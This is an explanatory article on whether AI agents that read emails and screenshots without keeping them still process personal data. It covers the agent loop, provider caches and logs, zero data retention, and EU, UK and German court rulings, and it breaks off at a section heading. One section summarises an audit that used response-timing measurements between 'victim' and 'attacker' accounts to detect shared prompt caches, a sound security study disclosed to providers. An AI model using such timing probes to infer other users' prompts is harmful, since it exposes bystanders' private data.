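# Does an AI agent use personal data when it reads something and keeps nothing?

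## What happens when an AI agent reads an email

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and equips with tools, such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a calendar. A chatbot without tools works only from its training and what the user types, but an agent can fetch material and act on it. A user can therefore give it a whole task, such as clearing the inbox, booking a train or finding a free evening.

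Most such tasks involve other people's information. An inbox consists largely of what others wrote, and a calendar lists the people its owner meets. Many providers respond to worries about this by saying that they keep nothing. When the agent reads messages to produce an answer, the text passes through working memory and nobody intends to keep a copy. This is called transient processing. Whether it counts as using personal data matters because privacy laws attach duties to such use, including having a legal ground for it and answering requests from the people concerned. The laws differ on when those duties begin.

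### The agent loop

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), describes a loop in which the model works out the next step towards a goal, takes it, receives the result and repeats the process until the job is finished. Suppose a woman called Maya asks her assistant to find an evening for dinner with two friends.

1. The software around the model assembles a context window, which is the text and images that the model can take into account. So far it holds the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and Maya's request.
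2. The model runs once. A model run is the computation that turns the window into output, and here the output is a tool call: a short piece of structured text that names the mailbox search and supplies search terms, perhaps the two friends' names.
3. Ordinary software carries out the call, using the access that Maya granted when she connected her account. The mail service sends back the matching messages.
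4. The software adds those messages to the window and runs the model again. This time the output may be a call to open more messages, or to look at the calendar.
5. Maya's calendar sits on a web page, so the agent works through the screen. The software takes a screenshot, puts the picture in the window and runs the model, whose output is a click or a scroll. Another screenshot captures the result.
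6. When the output contains no further tool call, the loop ends and the text goes to Maya.

The agent's answer to Maya is one word, "Thursday". To produce it, the agent took 6 screenshots of the calendar and opened 40 emails from 15 people. It needed only 3 of those emails. One of the 40 emails mentions that one of the two friends has hospital treatment on Tuesdays. Maya cannot tell from the answer whether that fact affected it. The agent wrote nothing to memory, where some agents keep notes from one session to the next.

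The model carries nothing over from one run to the next, so the software has to assemble the window afresh for each call, normally with everything it has gathered so far. An email that enters the window before the third of twelve calls therefore goes through the model ten times. (Providers often cache part of this work to save money, which bears on whether they really keep nothing.)

Thirty-seven of the 40 emails contributed nothing, although nothing malfunctioned. A search returns whatever matches, and the model often can't tell that a message is irrelevant until the message is in its context window. A mail search at least returns separate messages, whereas a screenshot of a week's calendar captures every appointment on the page. Lahjouji and Colaco connect this surplus with autonomy, because the more independently an agent works, the more it builds its own queries, picks its own sources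 and retrieves data it doesn't return, while the user observes less of the process. They add that agents often have wider permissions than any single task requires, as Maya's assistant did when it needed 3 emails and had access to the whole mailbox.

The loop also changes where a privacy problem can occur. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the developer of a plain chatbot could protect privacy in one place, by filtering the final answer. A filter on Maya's answer would miss the hospital treatment, because the answer contained only the name of a weekday. The treatment appeared mid-run, in the retrieved messages, and the agent could have disclosed it without including it in the answer, for example in search terms sent to a restaurant's booking site.

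### Why the model itself does not change

It is natural to suppose that a model which reads an email has learned its contents, in the way that a person would. Reading alone does not have that effect. A language model consists of weights, often many billions of numbers, which determine how it turns input into output. Training is the process that sets them. The developer's program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the rule is

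w_new = w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the way the error responds to each weight, and η for a small step size. After a great many such steps the weights carry traces of the training text, which is why a model can sometimes reproduce passages from it.

Running a model does not change its weights. The output is a function f(w, x) of the weights w and the context window x, which here includes the email about the hospital. The email can influence the answer as strongly as anything from training, and during the run the chip holds intermediate values derived from it. Those values disappear when the run ends unless the software saves them. The next customer of the same model gets the same w with a different x, so no question they ask can retrieve what the email said about the friend's Tuesdays.

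The email could still affect a model's weights if the provider stored Maya's conversation and later trained the model on it, but the provider would then have kept a copy.

An assistant can also appear to learn while its weights stay fixed, usually by saving notes about the user and placing them in later context windows. OpenAI promotes its dots, a line of always-on personal assistants, partly by saying that they learn their owner's preferences over time (*dots のご紹介*, the Japanese launch announcement, 2026). Such an assistant has to store something about its user. Maya's assistant kept nothing of the sort, so "it reads but does not keep" describes the design of one run and is not a general truth about agents. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, makes a similar distinction in its February 2026 guidance. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington,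 the AEPD separates an agent's short-term context from its long-term stores and its technical logs because each raises its own problems.

### The people in the run

Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Even ordinary details count, such as a sender's name and address or a calendar entry for lunch with a colleague. An email about "my sister" contains personal data even if it doesn't name her, as long as the reader could work out who she is. The friend's hospital treatment is much more sensitive personal data because it concerns health.

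Some of this information is Maya's own, and she chose to let the assistant see it. The rest belongs to bystanders, people whose data an agent reads although they are not its users. Here, the bystanders are the 15 senders and anyone they mentioned. Maya connected her mailbox without asking them, as nearly everyone does.

European data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), places its duties on controllers, who decide why and how to handle personal data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. If an employer gives its staff an assistant that runs on a rented model, the employer is normally the controller and the model's provider a processor. The roles are harder to assign for someone like Maya, who uses an assistant for her own social life. The agent itself is neither a controller nor a processor. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD regards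 an agent as a technical means of handling data, and the organisation that deploys it remains legally responsible however autonomously it operates.

### How many people use such agents

Errands like Maya's are now common, although the figures are patchy. Meta's Muse, an agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel, became available on 8 September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most frequent use. Zuckerberg also listed connecting the agent to email or calendars as a popular use, but did not say what share of users had done so (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, in Ukrainian).

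Setting up an agent is easy. According to internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, some weeks after the launch just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and over 4 million used it in any way.

OpenAI has published no comparable count for dots, but access to them has widened quickly. According to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and extended them across its plans to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The GDPR or a law close to it applies in all three. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

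ChatGPT can search Apple's iCloud mail and calendars on every plan, including the free one, as Mangalam (2026) reported in *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins*. Singh (2026), a technology journalist, explained how to link several email accounts in *I connected multiple Gmail accounts to ChatGPT*. He had linked four, covering his work and private life, so anyone who writes to any of them is a potential bystander.

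Surveys suggest lower use than company figures do. About 8% of American adults use agentic AI, according to a survey of 7,675 people reported in Rijo (2026), *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*. That would be roughly 20 million people, though "agentic AI" includes tools that never access a mailbox. The pool of potential new users is growing fast. Polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, reported in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, found that the share of American adults who use any kind of AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

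Laguilles (2026) reported in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* that 26% of 1,442 Australian adults would consider a personal agent and 51% would not. Half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday activities without checking with them first.

None of these figures covers connected mailboxes, so the number of people in Maya's position is a guess. Many more people must be in the position of her 15 correspondents. Someone who refuses to use an agent can still become a bystander, because whoever receives their email decides whether an agent reads it.

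### Retention, access and inference

A privacy rule needs some event to trigger its duties. Statutes use various words for that event, such as processing, collection or interception, and some combine several. But much of the disagreement about agents like Maya's is about which of three triggers to use.

Under an access trigger, duties begin when someone reads personal data or performs any other operation on them, whether or not the data are stored. In Maya's run, duties would begin with the first search result and cover all 40 emails and all 6 screenshots.

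Under an inference trigger, duties begin or become stricter when a model infers something new about a person, meaning that it works out a fact that isn't stated in any text. (Engineers also use "inference" for any model run.) Maya's run would count only if the agent went beyond what it read, for instance by concluding from the Tuesday treatment which illness the friend has.

Under a retention trigger, duties begin only when someone stores the data. Maya's run would fall outside the rule if no log or cache kept a copy of what the agent read.

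## Checking whether anything is really kept

Under a retention trigger, the answer for Maya's run depends on whether any copy of what the agent read remains after the run ends. A provider's assurance that "we do not retain your data" usually covers only that company's handling of certain requests, and Maya's emails pass through several companies' systems. Suppose a small firm built her assistant and rents the model through an API, the interface by which one company's software sends requests to another's. The firm's servers, the model provider and any website the agent contacts can each keep something.

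The word "retain" also has a technical meaning. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage, as opposed to working memory) after returning the response. A company can therefore hold something derived from an email in memory for an hour and still count as retaining nothing under this definition.

The survey by Lahjouji and Colaco lists six channels worth checking because an agent can leak data through them: the queries it writes, the results it gets back, the details it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, its notes in memory and its final answer. They found no benchmark that tests an agent against a single privacy policy everywhere it handles data, so anyone checking a provider's claim to keep nothing has to check each place separately.

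### Working memory and the prompt cache

The emails first reach the memory of the assistant's server, which assembles the context window, and then the GPUs, the chips that run the model. There the model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that later tokens draw on. In simplified form, what the model draws from the text when it reaches token t is

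c_t = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + a_t·v_t

where v_i is the value of token i, and the weight a_i is larger the better that token's key matches what the model needs at position t. The sum never includes later tokens. If two prompts begin with the same text, the keys and values for that shared opening are therefore identical, and the provider can save them and skip the work next time. Engineers call the saved material a prompt cache.

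Agents benefit from caching more than chatbots do, because each call sends the whole window again. At the prices OpenAI charges for most of its recent models, sending the same long text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as one ordinary pass with caching, and ten times as much without it. By default, OpenAI caches everything up to the latest user message or tool result. In Maya's run that includes the emails as soon as the mail search returns them.

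OpenAI keeps a cache entry on these models for at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays for that, and for no more than 24 hours. It may write encrypted entries to storage on the GPU machines, and customers cannot clear them manually. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds its entries only in memory, for a minimum of five minutes or one hour, and then deletes them "promptly, though not immediately". Microsoft typically clears its in-memory cache after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and offers an extended version that lasts up to 24 hours.

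Google's practice appears to have changed. Its earlier page, *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, described a cache that held data only in memory, separately for each project, for 24 hours. The newer *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* also lists a durable cache, and Google enables both caches by default for the models that support them.

OpenAI stresses that its cache holds keys and values, not the text itself. But the model can continue from these saved numbers as if it had just read the email, so someone with access to both the numbers and the model could ask about the friend's Tuesdays. That access would normally require being inside the provider's systems, and the opportunity lasts hours at most.

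A developer can check that this copy exists. With each response, OpenAI and Anthropic report how many tokens they wrote to the cache. If that number jumps on the call after the mail search, the cache holds something derived from the emails.

### The audit of prompt caches

A cache shared between customers can also reveal information about one customer's prompts to another. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect this from outside. A model begins its response sooner when the start of the prompt is already in the cache, so response times can show whether somebody recently sent the same text.

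They used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker". The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measured how long the first token of the response took. For comparison, the attacker also sent fresh random prompts, which could not have been in any cache. The researchers collected 250 timings of each kind and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic here is

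D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of responses that began within time t when the attacker reused the victim's opening, and F_miss(t) is the same share for fresh prompts. Without caching, the two sets of times should be similar, so D should be small. The researchers reported a cache only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, with further corrections for repeated testing. They tested first within a single account, then across two accounts in the same organisation, and finally across two unconnected accounts.

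Tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared its cache only within an organisation, as the company's documentation stated, and so did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

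An attacker could use a fast response only to confirm a guess about what somebody sent, and the guess had to match from the first token onwards. To confirm the email about hospital treatment, a stranger would have to reproduce the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, Maya's request and every message before the email. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time and failed, partly because each guess enters the cache and spoils the next measurement. They thought an attack was more plausible when the prompt is a known form with a few blanks for personal details.

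The test can show that a cache exists, but a negative result does not rule one out. DeepSeek openly offered caching, and its API reported how many tokens came from the cache, yet the researchers could not detect any difference in speed.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers what they had found, and at least five made changes before publication. OpenAI ended the cache sharing the researchers had detected and now says it never shares caches across organisations. Anthropic isolates caches by organisation, and on some platforms by workspace. Microsoft keeps them separate between subscriptions.

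Isolating caches by organisation may not protect Maya from other users of her assistant. The provider treats the firm behind the assistant as one organisation, so all the firm's users may share a cache. OpenAI lets developers assign each user a separate key to stop one from probing for another's prompts, but developers have to do this themselves. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates a similar problem with OpenRouter, a gateway that passes many customers' requests to model providers. If the gateway uses the same credentials for all its customers, a provider could treat unrelated customers as one organisation.

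### Logs, saved conversations and traces

Providers keep abuse-monitoring logs to detect misuse. These logs contain readable text and usually last much longer than caches. By default, OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days for most of its API, and they may include prompts, responses and the results of automatic filters. Google keeps Gemini API prompts, the context supplied with them and the outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Microsoft employee Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, gave a limit of 30 days for Azure's OpenAI service.

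Anthropic says that by default it does not retain conversation content sent through its API, except with its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and which include Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires content sent to them to be kept for at least 30 days.

Every call sends the whole context window, so the log could hold the sentence about the friend's treatment once for each call after the email arrived, even though the answer never mentions it.

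Some features also store a conversation so that software can resume it. OpenAI calls this stored data application state. The overview of the Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces for building agents, lists "None" for application state but refers to exceptions, which include storage for at least 30 days unless the developer sets "store" to false. OpenAI keeps hosted conversations and agents until someone deletes them. Anthropic does the same with session transcripts from Managed Agents, a service that runs the agent loop on Anthropic's servers.

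Developers often keep their own copies. A trace is a step-by-step record of a run that helps developers find out why an agent went wrong, and it can include every search and every message that came back. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes developer logs, separate from the abuse logs, that cover everything from request to response. Google turns them on by default for one of its interfaces and, since 26 October 2026, for the standard interface in new projects, but the project owner can turn them off. Anthropic lets customers send traces to an outside monitoring service, which keeps them under its own terms.

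The longest retention period in these documents applies to workplaces, where Anthropic stores transcripts available through its Compliance API for six years by default. They cover sessions of its Cowork and Claude Code apps, including sessions on employees' own machines, although an organisation can set its own period for those. If Maya's employer had set up such an assistant for her, the emails in the transcript could still be stored after she left the job.

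### Copies outside the model provider

When Maya's agent reads her calendar, software takes six screenshots. With Anthropic's computer-use tool, that software runs in the customer's own environment and stores the screenshots there, on the firm's server or Maya's laptop, until the firm's code deletes them. The developer also stores any notes written with Anthropic's memory tool and decides how long to keep them. Maya's assistant wrote no notes, but its developer is better placed than Anthropic to confirm that.

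A search index can hold far more than an agent reads in one run. Some assistants make a mailbox searchable by converting each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Lahjouji and Colaco note that attackers can recover text from embeddings, and that search scores can reveal whether a particular document is in the collection. If Maya's assistant had such an index, it might cover every email she has ever received, including those the agent didn't open in this run. OpenAI keeps the indexes it hosts, called vector stores, until the customer deletes them.

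Each call to an outside tool sends data to that tool. *Agentic AI and data protection*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the AEPD's guidance, describes such a call as a partial export of data that the user, and even the controller, may not notice. If the agent searches a restaurant site for a quiet table near the hospital, the site may keep those words in its logs. OpenAI warns that the operators of MCP servers (tools connected through the Model Context Protocol) apply their own retention policies to the data they receive. When Gemini uses Google Search, Google stores the queries derived from the prompt for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. Developers who use the feature cannot turn this storage off.

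Splitting work among agents also creates more copies. If the main agent asks a second one to handle the calendar, the second has its own context window, cache entries and logs. If the second agent runs on another company's model, that company's retention terms also apply.

Finally, the answer, "Thursday", probably stays in Maya's chat history. If the agent books a table or writes to her friends, the recipients also keep what it sent. Maya wants to keep the answer, so it makes sense to judge it separately from the emails and screenshots the agent read to produce it.

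The periods below come from documentation current in late 2026, apart from Google's cache figure, which comes from its earlier page.

| Place | What it can hold from Maya's run | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and server memory | Emails, screenshots, intermediate values | Until the run ends |
| Prompt cache | Keys and values computed from the emails | OpenAI: 30 minutes to 24 hours. Anthropic: at least 5 minutes or 1 hour. Google: 24 hours in memory |
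| Abuse-monitoring logs | Full prompts and responses | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Google: 55 days. Anthropic: at least 30 days for Covered Models |
| Saved conversations | Full prompts and responses | OpenAI: 30 days or until deletion. Anthropic: until deletion for Managed Agents |
| Debugging traces | Each step, including retrieved emails | The developer or monitoring service decides |
| Screenshots | Every appointment on the calendar page | The developer decides |
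| Memory files | Notes about Maya and her friends | The developer decides |
| Search index | Embeddings, often with the text, of the whole mailbox | OpenAI: until deletion |
| Outside tools | Search terms, web addresses, booking details | Each tool's own terms. Google: search queries, up to 3 days |
| Sub-agents | Whatever the main agent passes on | The periods above, for each sub-agent |
| Output | The answer and any message or booking | Until Maya or the recipients delete it |

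### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a contract term that providers grant to businesses case by case. At OpenAI, it removes customer content from the abuse-monitoring logs and treats the "store" option as false even if the developer's software sets it to true. At Anthropic, it means the company keeps no prompts or responses at rest after it has answered. Neither company switches off prompt caching for these customers, so Maya's emails can remain in the cache as keys and values after a run that fully complies with the contract.

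Anthropic's term does not apply to its consumer plans, so someone who uses the Claude app on a Free, Pro or Max plan cannot have it. It also does not cover Managed Agents, files uploaded for later use, batch jobs (which Anthropic keeps for 29 days), the containers in which Claude runs code (which can last 30 days), or connections to outside tools through Anthropic's MCP connector.

A customer with zero data retention can have data kept without noticing, because Anthropic's API accepts requests that use excluded features and applies those features' ordinary retention periods. Customers under Anthropic's separate arrangement for US health data usually get an error message instead. A firm with zero data retention may therefore still have Maya's emails stored because one part of its software uploads them as files.

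Safety checks create further exceptions. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its systems flag them, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero data retention. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Maya's six screenshots would go through that scanner. OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

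Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in 2026 about whether zero data retention can continue as models become more capable. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention with Claude Fable 5, saying that some misuse shows up only across many requests. It was still requiring logs in August, when OpenAI previewed an alternative, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the plan, called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem, while the requests stay on infrastructure the customer controls.

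Anthropic has since announced something similar, which it is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime it offers eligible businesses a temporary zero-retention option for their internal use of the Fable models.

Both schemes protect a business from its model provider, and "zero" describes what the provider holds. They do much less for the friend whose treatment the email mentions, because the text still exists, now in storage that the assistant's developer controls.

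### The 2025 preservation order

OpenAI's 30-day limit has an exception for cases where the law requires longer retention, and it applied in 2025 because of a court order. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan. They argued that the chats OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence, such as examples of users obtaining newspaper articles through ChatGPT. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

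OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this on 26 June. The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers, except those with zero-retention agreements, whose data OpenAI had not stored. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and Wang approved this on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats had stopped on 26 September, but it still had to hold what it had already saved and keep preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had flagged. In a separate dispute in the same litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

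If Maya's assistant had run in June 2025 through an ordinary API account, the order could have required OpenAI to keep its logs long after the 30 days that she and her friends might have expected. A court can require a stored copy to be kept longer than planned, which is a good reason to treat a 30-day log as a real copy. The order did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve.

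### A checklist for one run

The checklist applies to the material the agent read. Whether holding data in memory for milliseconds legally counts as collecting or keeping it depends on the statutes that use those terms.

Content survives if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does the provider log prompts for this account and this model? A zero-retention contract has to cover both, and some contracts apply to only one organisation or project.
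- Does the software use saved conversations, hosted agents, uploaded files, batch jobs or code containers, or leave a storage option at its default?
- Do traces or developer logs include the results of tool calls?
- Does any program save screenshots, memory notes or a search index?
- Did the agent pass details from the emails to an outside tool, or to a sub-agent whose provider keeps them?
- Did a safety system flag the run, or does a court order cover the account?

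With the default settings of OpenAI's Responses API or the Gemini API, Maya's run falls into this group at the first question.

If every answer above is no, but the provider's usage figures show that it wrote tokens to a prompt cache during the run, a technical copy survives briefly. The checker should note the cache's maximum lifetime, whether it is in memory or in storage, and who shares it. A carefully built assistant with zero data retention will usually fall into this category.

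Nothing is kept if every answer is no and the provider wrote nothing from the emails to a cache. On OpenAI's recent models, a developer can prevent cache writes by choosing explicit caching and marking no text for saving, but then pays full price for the same 40 emails on every call.

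## Deciding under EU and UK law, where any operation on personal data counts

Suppose the developer of Maya's assistant turns off every log and trace and can show that nothing from the 40 emails outlived the run. This makes almost no difference to whether EU and UK data protection law applies, which depends on whether the data are personal and whether anyone has performed an operation on them. Storage is only one such operation, so the GDPR works as an access trigger. Courts have had several chances to make an exception for data that vanish within seconds, and they have mostly declined.

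### What the definitions cover

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could pick them out directly or indirectly, for instance by a name, a location or some feature of their health or social life. Article 4(2) defines processing as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data", whether or not it is automated. Its examples include retrieval, consultation and use, as well as collection and storage. Erasure is also listed, which is awkward for a provider that relies on prompt deletion, because deleting personal data is itself processing.

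Under Article 2(1), the GDPR applies to all processing that is wholly or partly automated, but to purely manual processing only if the data belong to a filing system or are meant to go into one. A doorman who glances at a guest's identity card, hands it back and writes nothing down is therefore usually outside the law. This is the only place where the GDPR's scope depends on something like keeping data, and the exception doesn't cover an AI agent because its processing is automated.

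The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the UK version has the same definition of processing. British courts may take into account judgments that the EU's Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020, but they need not follow them.

### The Czech app that stored and sent nothing

The closest precedent for Maya's run is the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment (Eighth Chamber) of 5 October 2023 in Case C-659/22, which concerned a phone app called čTečka.

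From 3 January 2022 the Czech health ministry let people into certain venues and events only if they could show a recent negative test, a completed vaccination or a past infection. Organisers had to check this with the ministry's app by scanning the QR code on a visitor's EU COVID certificate. The app showed the visitor's name, date of birth and whether the certificate was valid. Tapping a button showed the rest, including the vaccine, the number of doses and the date of any positive test. The app displayed the data only for a moment and didn't retain them or send them anywhere. It could work offline, and needed the internet only to update the validation rules and the keys for checking certificates.

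A man identified as RK asked the Czech Supreme Administrative Court to annul the measure. The court first had to know whether the GDPR applied, and it had doubts. It thought that converting a QR code into readable text and displaying it might be too slight to count as processing, especially as neither step created a risk of misuse when the data was not sent anywhere. It saw a stronger case for counting the validity check, because the app compared a person's health data, such as a vaccination date, with the rules in force. It also wondered whether several steps, each too small to be processing alone, might amount to processing together.

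Nobody disputed that the certificates contained personal data, since each one names its holder. To decide whether checking them was processing, the Court of Justice started from the words "any operation", which showed that the legislature wanted a broad concept, and from the list of examples, which includes consultation and use. It added that a broad reading helps to make the fundamental right to data protection effective. By scanning the code, the app enabled the person at the door to consult personal data and use them to judge whether the visitor met the health requirements. The judgement was also automated, and appeared as a green or red mark. The check was therefore processing, and the GDPR applied.

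The judges found support in the EU regulation that created the certificates, which states that the GDPR applies to their use. It also bars border authorities and transport operators from keeping the data they read when checking travellers. Its drafters evidently thought the GDPR could apply to a check even when no data was kept.

The judgment is relevant beyond this regulation because the Court reached its answer from Article 4(2) first and used the regulation only to corroborate it. A chamber of three judges also decided the case without an Advocate General's opinion, which the Court may do when a case raises no new point of law.

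The Court's reasoning is weaker on the doubt about risk. Beyond a general appeal to effectiveness, the Court never explained why an operation that cannot lead to misuse needs regulating. But if reading without storing fell outside the law, an organisation could examine anyone's health records for any purpose, act on what it found, and have no duties to the person under that law as long as it then deleted the data. A visitor whom the app rejected was refused entry whether or not the phone kept his data.

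An operation that counts as processing may or may not be lawful. The Court left it to the Czech judges to check whether the measure complied with the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR and had a legal ground under Article 6.

### A spoken answer

Five months later the Court considered oral disclosure, which leaves even less behind. Endemol Shine Finland, a television production company, had asked a district court to tell it orally whether a contestant in one of its competitions was or had been involved in criminal proceedings. The district court refused, and the company appealed, arguing that speaking to someone is not processing.

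In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), Case C-740/22, the Court held that disclosing personal data orally is processing. Article 4(2) lists disclosure as an example of processing and doesn't require it to take any particular form. According to Panopticon's *Oral disclosures as acts of data processing*, a blog post by data protection barristers, the judges reasoned that people could otherwise avoid the GDPR by disclosing data orally instead of in writing.

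The case also shows that the GDPR covers manual processing only when the data is in a filing system or intended for one. Speaking is not automated, so the Court had to decide whether the information came from a filing system. It did, because the district court held it in its records. The answer might have been different if a clerk had merely remembered an old trial. This test doesn't matter when Maya's agent reads an email, because that reading is automated.

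Panopticon notes that the ruling doesn't bind British courts but regards it as a safe guide for organisations in the UK.

### Why Germany's Constitutional Court changed its mind

German judges took the opposite view for a decade. Their cases concern the constitutional right to informational self-determination, which gives everyone a say over how others handle their personal data. The judges had to decide whether a police measure interferes with that right. That differs from the question in Article 4(2), but the facts are very close to those of an agent that reads data and discards it.

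Several German states allowed the police to photograph passing cars, have software read the number plates, and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. Nearly all the plates had no match, and the system deleted them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down two states' laws because they were vague and disproportionate, as it explained in its summary of this first ruling, *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008). But it held that a scan did not interfere with the right to informational self-determination if the comparison was prompt and found no match, and if both the law and the technology ensured that the plate stayed anonymous and was deleted at once without trace. In the court's view, the danger to a driver's freedom began only when the plate remained at the state's disposal.

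A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria then challenged the Bavarian version. The lower courts relied on the 2008 ruling. The Federal Administrative Court went furthest, finding no interference even when the software misread a plate and an officer looked at the picture before deleting it.

In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the same panel of the Federal Constitutional Court expressly abandoned its earlier view. It held that the scan interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the system records, whether or not the plate produces a match.

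Its main reason was that a search works only by checking everyone. The police therefore intend to include the plates that turn out to be irrelevant, and they have a specific interest in each passing car until the result comes back. Deleting the plate afterwards cannot undo that. In 2008 the judges had treated the plates that produced no match as a by-product. The court also pointed out that each driver may continue unhindered only if the list contains nothing about them. Such a check restricts freedom even if it has no consequences, because people in a free society can move about without the state registering them and without having to prove that they are law-abiding. The court thought it made matters worse that only a machine read the plates, because automation lets the police check far more people.

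The court kept an exception under which there is no interference if a system captures someone's data in an untargeted way and purely for technical reasons, then deletes the data immediately, anonymously and without a trace, and the authorities have no interest in it. The court also distinguished speed cameras, which measure every car but record a plate only when the driver is speeding.

Immediate deletion still mattered at a later stage, when the judges accepted that it made the interference considerably less serious for most drivers, because the comparison took seconds and nobody learned the result. But the scans were secret and covered many blameless people, so the judges found that the interference still had "considerable weight". The police therefore needed a correspondingly important reason to use the system, and parts of the Bavarian law failed.

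### Faces in Cardiff

British judges considered a similar argument about facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged a system that police had used near him in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. Cameras on a van filmed the crowd, and software turned each face into a biometric template, a set of measurements that it compared with templates of people on a watchlist. If there was no match, the software discarded the template almost instantly and no officer saw it. The police may have scanned half a million faces over about 50 deployments. They kept the ordinary video for up to 31 days, but the dispute was about the templates.

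The High Court dismissed the claim in 2019, but it rejected the police's argument that people the system did not match were unaffected. It held that the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights was engaged even if the system held a template for only a moment and no human could see it. The judges also held that the templates were personal data, including those of passers-by whose names the police could not know, because each template distinguished one person from everyone else.

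The Court of Appeal left those findings standing in 2020 and ruled for Bridges on other grounds. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police's assessment of the data protection risks was also defective, partly because it had wrongly assumed that there was no infringement of Article 8. (The Australian retailer Bunnings relied on equally quick deletion of shoppers' faces, but under a law that speaks of collecting.)

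Bridges matters for the UK because the main judgments of the Court of Justice came too late to bind British courts. It is a limited precedent for agents, because the court in Bridges was applying rules for police forces, and creating a facial template is far more intrusive than copying an email into working memory. Still, the case makes it hard to argue in the UK that an operation falls outside data protection law just because it is brief.

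### If nobody looks

In the Czech case a person read the screen, and the Court relied on the fact that the app enabled that person to consult the data. But only a program reads the 37 irrelevant emails in Maya's run. Maya's friend might reasonably feel that a sentence about hospital treatment does her no harm if no one ever sees it.

The text of the GDPR leaves little room for the view that processing requires a human reader. Its definition of processing expressly covers automated operations, and Article 2(1) includes those that are "wholly" automated. Requiring a human reader would exclude most of the large-scale data handling that the law exists to control, such as when a program rejects loan applications without anyone opening the files. The German court and the High Court in Bridges both dealt with data that no person saw, and neither thought this mattered to whether the right was affected.

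So broad a rule also covers spam filters, spell-checkers and the search box in any mail program, though few people regard these as threats to privacy. A law that treats everything as processing risks becoming a formality that everyone ignores. The GDPR addresses this by adjusting the duties to the risk, so a spam filter needs a legal ground but not much else. The absence of a human reader is a good argument for lighter duties, but a poor one for saying that the law doesn't apply.

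There is also less reason to be lenient with an agent than with a spell-checker, because an agent reads for meaning and acts on what it learns. If the agent saw that the friend has treatment on Tuesdays and therefore never considered Tuesday, her treatment affected a decision about her, although no human knew of it.

### If the reading is incidental

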